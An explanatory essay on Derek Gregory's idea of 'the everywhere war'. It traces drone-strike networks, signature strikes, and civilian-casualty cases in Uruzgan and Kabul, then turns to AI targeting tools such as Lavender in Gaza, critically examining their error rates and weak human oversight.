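# Derek Gregory's "everywhere war" and AI-enabled remote warfare

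## What Gregory meant by "the everywhere war"

"The everywhere war" is the geographer Derek Gregory's name for military and paramilitary violence that is no longer limited to declared war zones, set battlefields or uniformed forces. He used it as the title of an article in *The Geographical Journal* in 2011, ten years after the 11 September attacks. Other scholars at first used the phrase mostly to describe American drone strikes, and some have since applied it to computer algorithms as well.

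Gregory was a professor at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver when the article appeared, and had already written *The Colonial Present*, a book about Afghanistan, Palestine and Iraq. A French review, *Colonisation et technologie*, describes the book's subject as the wars that result from American foreign policy and the imagined geographies that make them possible. This kind of work belongs to critical geography. Critical geographers study how power produces and uses space, including borders, maps and war zones, and ask, for example, who decides where a war zone begins and ends.

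In the classical picture, a battlefield is a bounded piece of ground where opposing forces meet and may lawfully kill one another. A battlespace is a field of operations with no fixed edge, which includes the air, outer space and computer networks. The kill chain is the sequence of finding, identifying, approving and striking a target, then assessing the result. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. An autonomous weapon needs no such approval. Under the US Defense Department's 2023 definition, which Bareis and Bächle quote in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated. Drones do not necessarily meet this definition. Bareis and Bächle describe them as remote-controlled robots that carry out some subtasks, such as surveillance, by themselves.

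### Three borderlands

Gregory built his 2011 argument on three cases: the Afghanistan-Pakistan border, the US-Mexico border, and cyberspace. This account relies on Gregory's other writings and on scholars who report the article, not on the article itself. Ian Shaw, a geographer at the University of Glasgow, summarises the idea in the journal *Geopolitics* as a gradual spread of state violence into places far from any declared theatre of war, through asymmetrical and paramilitary battles in the world's borderlands.

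Gregory uses "borderlands" in two senses. The first is geographical and refers to the edges of former empires. Pulse Media's *War in the Borderlands* introduces a lecture in which he discusses conflicts there, and the abstract that the German university FAU published for a lecture on the same theme calls these regions "shatter-zones". The second sense is conceptual and refers to the borders of war itself, such as those between soldier and civilian or war and crime, which have also blurred. Each of the three cases combines the two senses differently.

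The border between Afghanistan and Pakistan is the Durand Line, which British officials drew through Pashtun country in 1893. Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters crossed it to escape American troops in Afghanistan, and American drones followed them into Pakistan, a country with which the United States was not at war. The border no longer marked the edge of the fighting. The strikes also blurred the distinction between soldier and spy, because the Central Intelligence Agency, a civilian body, ran them. In *More dirty dancing*, a later post on his blog, Gregory stresses that the two states collaborated, rather than one simply overriding the other, and argues that several legal regimes together exposed the people of Pakistan's tribal areas to death. Those people also faced attacks by the Pakistan Air Force, which sent F-16s against Taliban leaders in North Waziristan.

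On the US-Mexico border, the distinction between soldiers and police breaks down. Mexico's government sent its army against the drug cartels in 2006. US border agencies acquired military equipment, including unarmed Predator drones, while politicians and commentators began to describe traffickers, and sometimes migrants, in the language of terrorism and insurgency. This is the hardest of the three cases to accept as war. Most academic databases count a conflict as a war only if it kills at least 1,000 people a year and has recognisable sides with political aims. Drug violence in Mexico killed well over 10,000 people in 2010, but cartels fighting each other and the state for smuggling routes don't clearly meet the second condition. A reader who thinks of war as organised violence for political ends could reasonably say that Gregory is describing militarised policing. Gregory would probably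 reply that the militarisation of policing is the change he is trying to identify.

The third case is cyberspace, where the boundary between military and civilian networks breaks down. In July and August 2008, around the time of Russia's short war with Georgia, attackers disabled Georgian government and media websites by flooding them with traffic. Much of it came from ordinary computers whose owners did not know that hackers controlled them, and the hackers themselves were not obviously soldiers. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was American and Israeli software that damaged the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The blog post *Drones, warfare, and policing* points out that it travelled by ordinary means, through USB drives, laptops and driver software, so civilian machines were part of this attack too. Gregory later counted the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance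 as a further dimension of the everywhere war, which extends the idea some way beyond violence in the ordinary sense.

### What "everywhere" does not mean

The phrase is not literally true, since most of the world is not at war on any given day. A year earlier, in *War and peace* (2010), Gregory had reviewed the main databases of armed conflict and found that the great majority of wars are fought within states and occur disproportionately in the global South. The agency's surveillance was also uneven. A leaked map showed Pakistan as the second most heavily watched country, after Iran.

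Gregory also did not think that technology had abolished distance. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman had written of a symbolic end to the era of space, and enthusiasts in the Pentagon talked about networks and satellites in much the same way. Gregory thought this "frictionless war" was as much hype as reality. *War and peace* also warns that general claims about limitless global war can become so abstract that "war" is little more than a metaphor for power. That warning applies to Gregory's own later slogan, "the everywhere war".

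Gregory insisted that war always happens somewhere in particular. Other geographers cite his 2014 essay *Drone geographies* for this point when they want to balance "everywhere" with a "somewhere". His own research also focuses on particular places. The publications he lists on the *Downloads* page of his blog include studies of Baghdad under occupation, of supply routes into Afghanistan and the "frictions of distance" along them, and of the last American drone strike in Afghanistan before the withdrawal. So "everywhere" describes where violence can break out, though it is far more likely in some places than others.

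The epigraph of *War and peace* suggests why Gregory still wanted a word as strong as "everywhere". It comes from a novel by Kamila Shamsie, in which an Afghan character tells an American woman that countries like hers always fight wars, "but always somewhere else". For people in such countries, the phrase "the everywhere war" corrects the idea that war happens somewhere else.

### The groundwork: three spaces of violence

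The same essay sets out most of the concepts behind the 2011 article. It begins with two ideas of "new war" that took hold after the Cold War. One was the Revolution in Military Affairs, the American-led programme of fighting with small specialised forces, constant surveillance and precision weapons. Mary Kaldor and Herfried Münkler described the other, in which militias and warlords live off plunder and smuggling and prey on civilians. Accounts of these wars usually portray the first kind as clean and lawful and the second as barbaric.

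Gregory objects that each kind of war "bleeds into the other". The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with an advanced air force and, on the ground, the militias of the Northern Alliance. By Gregory's account, those militias suffocated or shot thousands of Taliban prisoners in shipping containers. In Iraq, at the height of operations, about 180,000 private contractors supported some 160,000 American troops, and improvised bombs and guided missiles hit the same streets. In his view, separating the two kinds of war mainly makes one side's killing look reasonable.

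To show how that happens, Gregory describes three spaces that advanced militaries produce. Each is a way of seeing and ruling a place that makes certain kinds of violence possible there.

The first space is the space of the target, where planners reduce a place and its people to coordinates on a grid. Changes in speed and accuracy show how far this had gone by 2010. In the 1991 Gulf War it took three days to identify a target, bomb it and check the damage, but by then the US Air Force envisaged a kill chain of under two minutes. The standard measure of accuracy, the radius within which half of all strikes should land, had shrunk from 3,300 feet over Germany in the Second World War to between 10 and 40 feet under ideal test conditions. People usually infer from such numbers that civilians are safer, which Gregory calls a half-truth at best. A bomb that hits a power station precisely also cuts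 off power to hospitals, sewage plants and pumping stations, and planners often choose the power station because of its place in that network.

The second is the alien space of the enemy Other, in which distant people are seen as fundamentally different and "their" country as the reverse of "ours". Gregory's example is the American counterinsurgency doctrine that told soldiers to learn local culture. He grants that this was a considerable advance, but objects that the doctrine placed the causes of violence entirely in the foreign culture and the effort to understand entirely in the American one, leaving no common ground between them.

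Law creates the third space, the exception, by removing people from its protection or its reach. In the clearest case, the Bush administration treated Guantánamo Bay as outside the United States when prisoners asked American courts to review their detention, and as inside it when the convention against torture came up. Gregory argues that such places, often described as lawless, are the product of much work by lawyers. He quotes Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, as saying that "international law progresses through violations".

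Pakistan's tribal areas, the setting of the first 2011 case, fit all three descriptions, which may be why they became Gregory's standard example. Cyberspace fits less well because, although it has many targets, it is hard to say whose alien land it is.

### Why the battlefield disappeared

Gregory was one of several scholars who noticed around this time that wars no longer had edges, and they disagreed about the cause.

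The legal scholar Frédéric Mégret (2011), in *War and the Vanishing Battlefield*, sees the battlefield's disappearance as a deliberate attempt to escape legal limits. The laws of war permit killing that would be murder in peacetime, but that permission has traditionally applied only on the battlefield. A government that declares the whole world a battlefield claims the permission everywhere. Mégret draws on the lawyer David Kennedy's address *Modern War and Modern Law* (2007) for the idea that a battlefield is "a rhetorical and legal claim". If that is right, whoever calls a place a battlefield is making a claim that others can contest.

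Antoine Bousquet, a scholar of international relations, describes a more gradual change. In a 2017 University of Birmingham talk, *Disappearance battlefield age global targeting*, Bousquet traces it to what weapons could hit. A soldier with an early musket could not usefully aim at anything beyond 75 metres, so armies lined men up and had them fire together. By the First World War, a sniper could hit a man at 300 metres and artillery could reach 20 kilometres. Massed troops were now easy targets and no longer necessary, so armies spread them out. Motor vehicles and radio let them spread further. Then total war made factories and morale part of an enemy's strength, and bombers attacked both. After 1945 the US military compiled a "bombing encyclopedia" of places it might strike. Gregory puts it at 80,000 entries by 1960, and Bousquet at 800,000. In Bousquet's account, the battlefield had been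 disappearing since the nineteenth century, and he wonders whether it was ever more than a brief and inconsistent phase.

The Japanese legal scholar Kohki Abe (2013) partly supports that doubt in *The End of War and the Globalized Battlefield*. In the standard legal history, Europeans constructed the classic battlefield as a norm in the nineteenth century. That norm describes how some states agreed to fight each other, and colonial wars would have looked different even then.

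The two explanations partly overlap. Mégret, too, complains that scholars view these changes mostly through the "War on Terror", and Bousquet gives legal argument a large role in the last stage. They still differ over responsibility. If officials dissolved the battlefield on purpose, they could stop, but no change of government policy will bring it back if the range and accuracy of weapons dissolved it.

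Bousquet's own evidence on "kill boxes" helps to decide between the two arguments. A kill box is a block of airspace and ground within which pilots may fire at will for a set time. In the 1991 Gulf War, kill boxes covered areas the size of New York City inside a recognised war zone. During the war on terror, American forces drew them tightly around a single suspect, often in countries where the United States was not formally at war. Better sensors and missiles explain why the boxes could shrink, but not why anyone thought it lawful to open one in Yemen. That step required lawyers, so Mégret's argument is stronger on this point.

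Gregory's position is somewhere between Bousquet's and Mégret's. In *Moving targets and violent geographies*, Gregory (2012) places the everywhere war at the end of a line that runs from the total war of 1914-1918 through America's "technowar" in South East Asia, and adds that there is an "enduring sameness" about modern war. This is the kind of long history Bousquet tells. But the stress on exception in *War and peace* is closer to Mégret, and Gregory never explains the everywhere war by technology alone.

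### A fact or a legal claim?

The phrase covers both, and Gregory does not always keep them apart. It is partly accurate as a description. Drones killed people in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, civilian agencies and contractors took on soldiers' work, and hostile software travels through household machines. Anyone can check these facts, and they do not depend on what a government's lawyers think.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, wrote in a classified 2004 memo that "the entire world is the battlespace". American officials went on to make the legal argument that strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen all belonged to a single armed conflict, so none of these countries had to be an official war zone. PeaceWomen's *Where is the Zone of Combat?* raises the question of where the battlefield is in a global war, and how anyone would recognise it. The American answer was in effect that the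 battlefield is wherever the suspect is. Bousquet points out that armies used to need a war zone before they could kill a target, whereas now the target's presence creates one.

In *Empire, faith and war*, a page of his blog, Gregory writes that the idea that armed conflict follows the suspect "licenses" the everywhere war. The idea therefore helps to bring about the situation it appears to describe. Critics have good reason to be careful with the word "everywhere", because repeating it as plain description concedes the point the lawyers were trying to win.

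The same page quotes a passage on how selectively governments apply the argument. The argument's defenders assume it will never be used among Western states or the permanent members of the UN Security Council. American drones will not kill an Islamic State suspect in Brussels or Paris without the Belgian or French government's consent, even if the local police cannot arrest the suspect. The passage calls the countries where the rule does apply the "semi-periphery", meaning states outside the inner circle or too weak to refuse.

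## How drone networks made individuals into targets

A government that claims the right to strike suspects wherever they are needs a way to find and reach them. After 2001, the United States used armed drones to do this. In 2010, it took almost 200 people to keep one drone on watch around the clock, although drones are often called unmanned.

### How a remote mission works

Most American drone missions over Afghanistan and Pakistan were remote-split operations, in which one crew launched the aircraft near the war zone and another flew it from thousands of miles away. The launch crew worked at an airfield such as Kandahar and used a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight to the aircraft. According to Gregory's *From a View to a Kill* (2011), pilots in the United States could not handle takeoffs or landings because their commands, sent from 7,000 miles away, arrived 1.8 seconds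 late.

Once the drone was in the air, the launch crew handed control of it to a pilot and a sensor operator in the United States, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Signals travelled by satellite between the aircraft and Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and by fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic between Ramstein and the United States. The sensor operator controlled the camera and the laser that marked targets.

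Many other people watched the same video. Image analysts, or "screeners", studied it at other American bases and sent the crew their findings through chat rooms. Commanders and military lawyers followed it from an operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, and some troops on the ground could receive it on laptops. For a planned target, staff spent 36 to 40 hours building a file of images and casualty estimates for the lawyers to review. If a target appeared suddenly, the lawyers had only minutes to review it. In either case, they had to validate the target, but a commander made the decision.

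A patrol of four Predators or Reapers, the two main types of armed drone, kept one aircraft over an area day and night while the others flew in or out or stood on the ground. In September 2010 each patrol involved 192 people, 133 of them outside the combat zone, according to Air Force figures that Gregory reproduces in *Moving targets and violent geographies*. Another count from the period gives a total of 185, also with 59 people near the fighting. The Air Force called this projecting power without vulnerability, which was true for the majority, who worked outside the combat zone.

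Gregory thinks drone crews were too close to the American side, and he disagrees with critics who complained that distance turned killing into a video game. Crews often said they were only eighteen inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen, and some followed the same person for weeks. But they could hear American soldiers calling for help over the radio, while the video of the Afghans had no sound.

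### From the Ho Chi Minh Trail to the Predator

The US military had built a cruder version of this network during the Vietnam War. To stop supplies moving down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, it planted sensors that detected sound and ground vibrations. Aircraft relayed the signals to early computer displays, where operators read them and sent bombers. This "electronic battlefield" could detect a truck but not locate it exactly, so the bombers covered the whole zone with weapons such as napalm and cluster bombs.

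In two other, separate experiments, crews in slow propeller planes watched districts closely enough to learn what was normal there, and unmanned aircraft sent back television pictures. Combining all three took decades. Predators flew over Bosnia with a satellite link in 1995, the Air Force test-fired a missile from one in February 2001, and armed Predators were over Afghanistan that October. If American forces knew who someone was, they could now aim at that person instead of a zone.

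The CIA did not always know whom it was targeting. In February 2002 it fired a missile at a "tall man" in Afghanistan whom it took for Osama bin Laden. Shaw (2013) recounts in *Predator Empire* that the missile killed civilians collecting scrap metal.

### Hunting particular people

In a conventional war, soldiers may legally kill an enemy soldier because he belongs to the other army, whatever his rank or job and whether he is shooting or asleep in barracks. A targeted killing, by contrast, is aimed at a particular person for what that person has done or might do. Gregory calls this shift the individuation of war, and in *Moving targets* he draws four consequences from it.

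Targeting individuals requires more intelligence gathering than targeting armies, because an army is hard to hide, while finding one man may mean searching the communications of everyone around him. Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda commander, moved between several houses in Pakistan's tribal areas. The US National Security Agency intercepted an email from his wife that revealed his location, and a drone killed him in October 2012. *The Territory of the Screen* (Gregory, 2016) reports that by the middle of that year the agency was processing more than 20 billion communications a day.

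A strike also resembles a verdict, because officials have to make a case against a particular person. Under President Obama, staff summarised the case on a slide known as a "baseball card", and lawyers and security officials vetted it. Obama decided the complex cases at a Tuesday meeting. The target had no lawyer, could not appeal, and usually did not know there was a case. Approval generally lapsed after 60 days. One former drone operator said the deadline encouraged commanders to fire when they got the chance, even with civilians nearby.

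Third, the person becomes a technical object: an image on a screen, a trace in a phone network and a heat signature on a sensor. Analysts who track a phone are tracking its SIM card, and suspects often swapped cards with friends or relatives, so a missile aimed at the phone could kill the wrong person.

Finally, when the target is a person, the battlefield moves with that person. This gave American officials a further argument for the borderless battlefield that Mégret criticised. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom Gregory follows here, points out that officials treat precision as a reason to strike anywhere, because if a missile affects only the target, it hardly matters which country the target is in. This argument uses precision, which is usually presented as a limit on war, to extend the area in which war is allowed.

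No army gives enemy soldiers a hearing before shooting at them, so a defender of the strikes could object to the comparison with a verdict. That objection is fair if the person really is an enemy fighter. But the Obama administration invoked both the laws of war, under which membership of the enemy force is enough, and self-defence against an "imminent" threat, which requires evidence about what the individual is about to do. Its lawyers stretched "imminent" to cover threats some way off, and only the government ever examined the evidence about the individual.

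### Signature strikes and patterns of life

A signature strike kills people whose behaviour on screen matches a suspicious pattern. The attackers do not know their names. In 2008 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, persuaded President Bush to allow such strikes in Pakistan. The CIA could then attack a convoy because it looked like al-Qaeda's, or a group because it entered a known safe house.

Shaw counts 9 drone attacks in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007 and 284 in the next four years. The number of militant leaders killed fell from 14 in 36 strikes in 2008 to 8 in 122 strikes in 2010. Shaw admits this does not prove signature strikes had replaced strikes on named people, since the CIA may instead have been missing its named targets more often. Either way, most strikes were killing people of lower rank, or people who were not militants at all. In March 2011 missiles hit a large meeting of tribal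 elders at Datta Khel in North Waziristan. American officials insisted that the dead were all militants, but a report by Stanford and New York University law clinics found that most of the 42 people killed were civilians.

Such a strike is based on a pattern of life, a record of someone's movements, contacts and habits that analysts assemble from drone video and phone data. They plot where each phone was and when, calculate how fast it was travelling and look for phones that were in the same place at the same time. They compare the result with what they regard as normal for the area. Someone then has to decide which departures from normal are dangerous, and the standard could be loose. State Department officials joked that the CIA would see "three guys doing jumping jacks" and report a terrorist training camp.

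For a strike on a named person, analysts start with an identity and look for a location, whereas for a signature strike they start with data about a whole population and pick out the people who resemble a threat. Picking them out is a classification task, which made it the step that software could most easily take over. By 2011 the Air Force had archived 400,000 hours of drone video, far more than its analysts could watch, and was testing software to label it. In *The Territory of the Screen*, Gregory describes algorithms that produced new suspects for the kill lists by searching intelligence databases for connections between people. People still checked the video before a strike, but much of the sorting that the Israeli military later reportedly gave to a system called Lavender in Gaza was already partly automatic.

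### Uruzgan, February 2010

Gregory's most detailed case comes from the Afghan province of Uruzgan. *From a View to a Kill* reconstructs it from a redacted transcript of the drone crew's conversations. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces were moving towards the village of Khod when a gunship crew noticed three vehicles about five miles away. The drone crew, operating a Predator from Nevada, began to follow the vehicles. The air controller with the soldiers had heard intercepted radio messages from unknown speakers and concluded that the vehicles were carrying Taliban.

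The controller had no laptop and could not see the video, and the image analysts could communicate only with the Predator crew, so the soldiers depended heavily on what the crew told them. When an analyst reported at least one child, the pilot complained that analysts were quick to see children but not rifles. The "possible children" were later described as "potential adolescents". When the passengers got out to pray, the crew took this as proof that they were Taliban. Helicopters attacked the convoy when it was 12 miles from Khod and no longer heading there.

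The attack killed at least 23 people and wounded more than a dozen, all civilians. They included shopkeepers, students and families visiting relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority that has traditionally opposed the Taliban.

An Air Force investigation concluded that the pilot's "strong desire to find weapons" had coloured his reports, and an Army inquiry called the crew's reporting unprofessional and inaccurate. Gregory accepts these findings but thinks that blaming individuals hides a fault in the system. The network connected the crew emotionally to American soldiers but not to the people in the vehicles. One transcript can't show how common this was, and a more careful crew might have behaved differently in the same position. Still, the analysts saw and reported at least one child, and other people in the network explained away what the cameras had shown, so better cameras would not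 have helped much.

### Kabul, August 2021

The last American drone strike before the withdrawal from Afghanistan went wrong in a different way. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later a Reaper drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres away. In *Midnight's Victims*, Gregory (2023) compares the military's account with what the driver was doing. His evidence includes official briefings, stills from the drone video, reporters' interviews with the driver's family and colleagues, and security camera footage from his office.

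The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an engineer who had worked for a California-based food charity since 2006. American commanders had intelligence that Islamic State's Afghan branch was using a compound and would attack with a white Corolla. They put as many as six Reapers over the compound. Ahmadi arrived there in a white Corolla at 8:52 that morning because his boss, whose house it was, had asked him to collect a laptop.

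The crews followed the car for eight hours. They saw Ahmadi and his colleagues, on an ordinary working day, carry bags, visit an office building and load the boot with containers of water, which analysts took for explosives. Ahmadi was taking the water home because his neighbourhood was short of it, and the office camera recorded him filling the containers. At 4:51 he reached home, where children came out to meet him. The missile struck two minutes later and killed ten members of the family, all civilians, including seven children.

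The mistake probably began with the compound. Ahmadi's boss told reporters that a new tenant next door had behaved suspiciously, and analysts later considered whether the neighbouring building was the real safe house. The car was a weak clue. In 2013, Kabul's traffic police chief said that about 80 per cent of the city's vehicles were Corollas. But once the crews had connected this Corolla to the plot, they interpreted everything else as part of it. For example, Ahmadi appeared to meet a motorcyclist, and intercepted messages had mentioned one. After the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, cited secondary explosions as evidence of a bomb. Experts consulted by the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* attributed any such explosion to a propane tank or petrol fumes.

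Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, defended the people involved. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, but Said argued that a viewer would have noticed only if they were looking for one. Gregory answers that looking for children is part of the screeners' job. He also asks how Ahmadi could have shown that he was a civilian when he did not know anyone was watching. It is hard to think of a way, since those watching took even his ordinary errands as evidence against him.

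### Does longer surveillance protect civilians?

Defenders of drones, by contrast, stress that a drone crew can watch a target for days, wait for bystanders to leave and call off an attack, while a bomber pilot passes over in seconds. Gregory thinks the legal scholars Michael Lewis and Emily Crawford make this case most forcefully. They argue that long surveillance helps crews tell fighters from civilians and so obey the laws of war to a degree that was impossible before.

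Some evidence supports their view. The day before the Kabul strike, an American drone attacked a suspected Islamic State planner in Jalalabad, and the crew reportedly waited until his wife and children had left. Shaw also reproduces figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a critic of the drone campaign, in which civilians made up at least 28 per cent of reported deaths from strikes in Pakistan in 2008 but only about 3 per cent in the first ten months of 2012. These are minimum counts from places that few reporters could reach. Even so, a fall that large suggests that crews were getting better at avoiding civilians.

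The CIA needed 16 strikes over 14 months to kill Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, and those strikes killed between 200 and 320 other people. MIT Technology Review's *After 20 years of drone strikes, it’s time to admit they’ve failed* (2021) reports that the US military several times believed it had killed the militant leader Khalil ur-Rahman Haqqani. He later appeared in public in Kabul, so those strikes presumably killed someone else.

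Uruzgan and Kabul are an imperfect test of Lewis and Crawford's argument, because in Uruzgan the crew was supporting soldiers who expected a fight, and in Kabul commanders feared another bombing within hours. Said stressed that planned strikes usually allow days to study a pattern of life. But General Frank McKenzie, who ran US Central Command, said that Kabul was "not a rushed strike" and cited the eight hours of observation as proof of care, although those hours also gave the crews more material to misread.

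Surveillance seems most useful for seeing who is standing near a target. It is much less reliable for confirming that the target is the right person, because that depends on information from outside the video. American forces in Kabul had withdrawn to the airport and could not send anyone to find out who lived in the compound. The United States was nearly always in that position in Pakistan's tribal areas, where it had no troops and few agents.

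### Shaw's "Predator Empire"

Shaw takes up the phrase "everywhere war" and makes the stronger claim that drones increasingly define it. He uses the term "Predator Empire" for the strategies, practices and technologies that the United States had arranged around targeted killing by drone.

Shaw's evidence comes mainly from official strategy documents. In 2011 the White House widened its counterterrorism strategy from al-Qaeda to its "affiliates" and "adherents", which could include people merely inspired by the group. In 2012 the Pentagon announced that it would no longer size its forces for long occupations, and its leaders promised more money for drones and special forces. Shaw concludes that the United States came to wage war without fixed geographic limits because its enemy might be anywhere. In his account, the American empire once relied on troops holding ground, but now it collects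 information about distant people and kills those whose patterns of life look threatening. It still needs bases, and he counts at least 60 for drones, including Camp Lemonnier in Djibouti, where about 16 drones took off or landed each day.

In *Empire in an age of robots and drones*, Shaw (2016) describes an empire that "never sleeps or blinks".

Gregory doubted that drones deserved such a large role. More than half of the bases on the list Shaw used were inside the United States. The aircraft had short ranges, about 770 miles for a Predator and 1,150 for a Reaper, and their main tasks included protecting troops as well as assassination. The Air Force did not go on to rebuild itself around drones either. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst whom Gregory quotes in *Midnight's Victims*, reported in 2021 that remotely piloted aircraft had stayed at 5 to 7 per cent of its fleet for ten years.

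Shaw was right that drones allowed presidents to fight in more countries with less political risk at home. In 2011 the Obama administration used them in Libya without asking Congress for approval, arguing in part that no American troops were in danger. But Predators and Reapers are slow and fly low enough for air defences to hit them. In 2013 the general in charge of the Air Force's combat aircraft called them "useless in a contested environment".

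## AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article for +972 Magazine, that the Israeli army had used software of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. In 2026 American forces used a system called Maven to help choose targets in Iran. Both are decision-support systems, since people approved the strikes, and much of the dispute about them is over how meaningful that approval was.

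### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy

Lavender scores people, and the Gospel lists buildings. Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when a target enters a particular place, often the family home. In the reported sequence, an officer approved a name from Lavender, Where's Daddy signalled that the man had come home, and the air force bombed the house.

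The most detailed technical account is a 2024 one by Human Rights Watch, which draws on a presentation and a book by two Israeli officers. In the February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

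The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. Analysts give the algorithm surveillance data on people they already suspect, the "positives". Everyone else is unlabelled, meaning only that nobody has classified them. The algorithm looks for features that the suspects share and scores the rest of the population by how closely they match. Officers then choose the score above which a person becomes a target. The method can work well if the known suspects are typical of all militants. But an intelligence agency mostly knows about the militants who were easiest to find, and the training data contain no confirmed civilians, so the algorithm cannot learn from known examples of harmless people with similar habits.

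The book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, suggests some of the features Lavender might use. Sariel described a "target machine" that could raise suspicion of someone for sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or for repeatedly changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used changes of phone or address, the war itself would have made people look suspicious, because on 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million residents of northern Gaza to leave their homes within 24 hours, and people in an emergency often borrow or swap phones.

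Less is known about the Gospel. Its target lists reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army bombs to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. In Abraham's earlier reporting, which The Conversation summarises, a former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory". Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with the function attributed to Where's Daddy, but could not confirm how it works. Abraham told Democracy Now! that Where's Daddy was designed to find men at home at night, with their families. The army seems to have used it to do the opposite of what the American drone crew did at Jalalabad, where they reportedly waited for the suspect's family to leave.

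The Israeli military has described Lavender differently, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It maintains that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software gathers the data and a person reviews the result, but they differ on how closely the person reviews it. That comparison is fair about human review, but if Human Rights Watch has identified the right tool, "database" is at best an incomplete description of the software, because an ordinary database does not estimate how likely someone is to be a militant.

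### What a 10 per cent error rate means

Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. Nover gives the same rate in *Israel’s lethal AI*, along with a total of 37,000 people marked. Together, these figures would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

The 10 per cent error rate is a share of the people on the list, not of everyone in Gaza. Gaza has about 2.2 million residents, so 3,700 mistakes amount to fewer than two per thousand. A system could therefore classify almost every civilian in Gaza correctly, and a tenth of its list could still be wrong. Lowering the threshold would add people with weaker evidence against them than those already listed, so the error rate would probably rise.

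The figure of 3,700 is not a death toll, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone it marked. It is also based on 37,000, the highest number the sources gave. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations, and that such broad definitions would distort the scores if the army used them to train the system.

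A larger omission is the people near the target. Fortune (2024) relays the claim that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member. Suppose it bombed ten suspects, nine of whom were militants, and killed 15 bystanders each time. The dead would be 151 civilians and 9 militants. If Lavender had made no mistakes, they would be 150 civilians and 10 militants. This is not an estimate, because 15 was reportedly a limit and not an average, but it shows that the bystander limit could affect civilian deaths far more than the software's accuracy. Nearly 15,000 Palestinians died in the first six weeks of the war, most of them women and children.

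One officer, whom Longreads (2024) quotes from Abraham's article, spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that a target was male might catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it could not catch a man marked by mistake.

### Speed and the "alibi"

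Lauren Gould, Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink focus on speed in a 2024 article, summarised by Utrecht University (2024). They argue that as armies computerise more of the targeting process, strikes come faster, human oversight weakens and more civilians are harmed. Keeping a "human in the loop", the usual answer to worries about military AI, is therefore a poor safeguard. They also describe a kind of psychic imprisonment, in which people in Gaza know that they are under constant surveillance but do not know which of their habits the software will pick up. Zamarai Ahmadi, the driver killed in Kabul, by contrast, did not know that he was being watched.

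Speed does not have to reduce oversight. If software collects in minutes the information that used to take an analyst days to gather, the analyst could use the time saved to check the result. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army used that time to attack more targets instead. Gould and her colleagues are right about what happened in Gaza, but their argument does not explain why commanders made that choice.

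Anthony Downey, of Birmingham City University, argues in *The alibi of AI* (2025) that the technology gives political leaders cover for killing on a scale they already wanted. He calls the human in the loop a "convenient fallacy". An army can point to the officer who approved a strike when critics accuse it of automated killing, and to the software's calculation when they ask why it chose that target. Downey also draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, especially under time pressure. He thinks that where people did intervene in Gaza, they mostly widened the definition of a target.

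Downey's claim that AI pushes people out of the decision is in tension with the claim that it gives them an alibi, since an alibi is useful only to someone who made a decision. The best way to reconcile the two is to separate the policy from the individual case. Commanders chose the threshold score and the number of bystander deaths they would accept, which left little for anyone to decide about a particular man. History also supports the "alibi" claim, because the army's idea of using disproportionate force predates Lavender. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, the Israeli general Gadi Eisenkot said of villages that fired on Israel, "We will apply disproportionate force".

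Downey cites an opposing view from Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who argued in 2022 that AI makes human judgement more important in war because software can optimise for a goal but people have to choose it. The war in Gaza is consistent with their argument, but it suggests that senior people can make this judgement once and have it applied thousands of times.

Gould and her colleagues begin with the experience of officers and civilians in Gaza. Downey begins with cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and prediction, and with critics of autonomous weapons such as Noel Sharkey and Lucy Suchman. Both reach conclusions close to Gregory's view of the kill chain, in which responsibility is spread through a network, but they don't build on the everywhere war or rely on his claim about where war takes place.

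### How well Gaza fits

Lavender extends Gregory's account of the individuation of war because it reportedly combined the CIA's two kinds of strike. It started from data on a whole population, as in a signature strike, but then identified a particular person by name and located their home. It also strengthens Gregory's comparison between a targeted killing and a verdict. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch objects that using a suspicion score replaces that presumption with a different one.

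The word "everywhere" fits Gaza much less well. The territory is about 40 kilometres long, and most of its people could not leave. All of it was plainly a war zone, so nobody had to argue that the battlefield followed a suspect.

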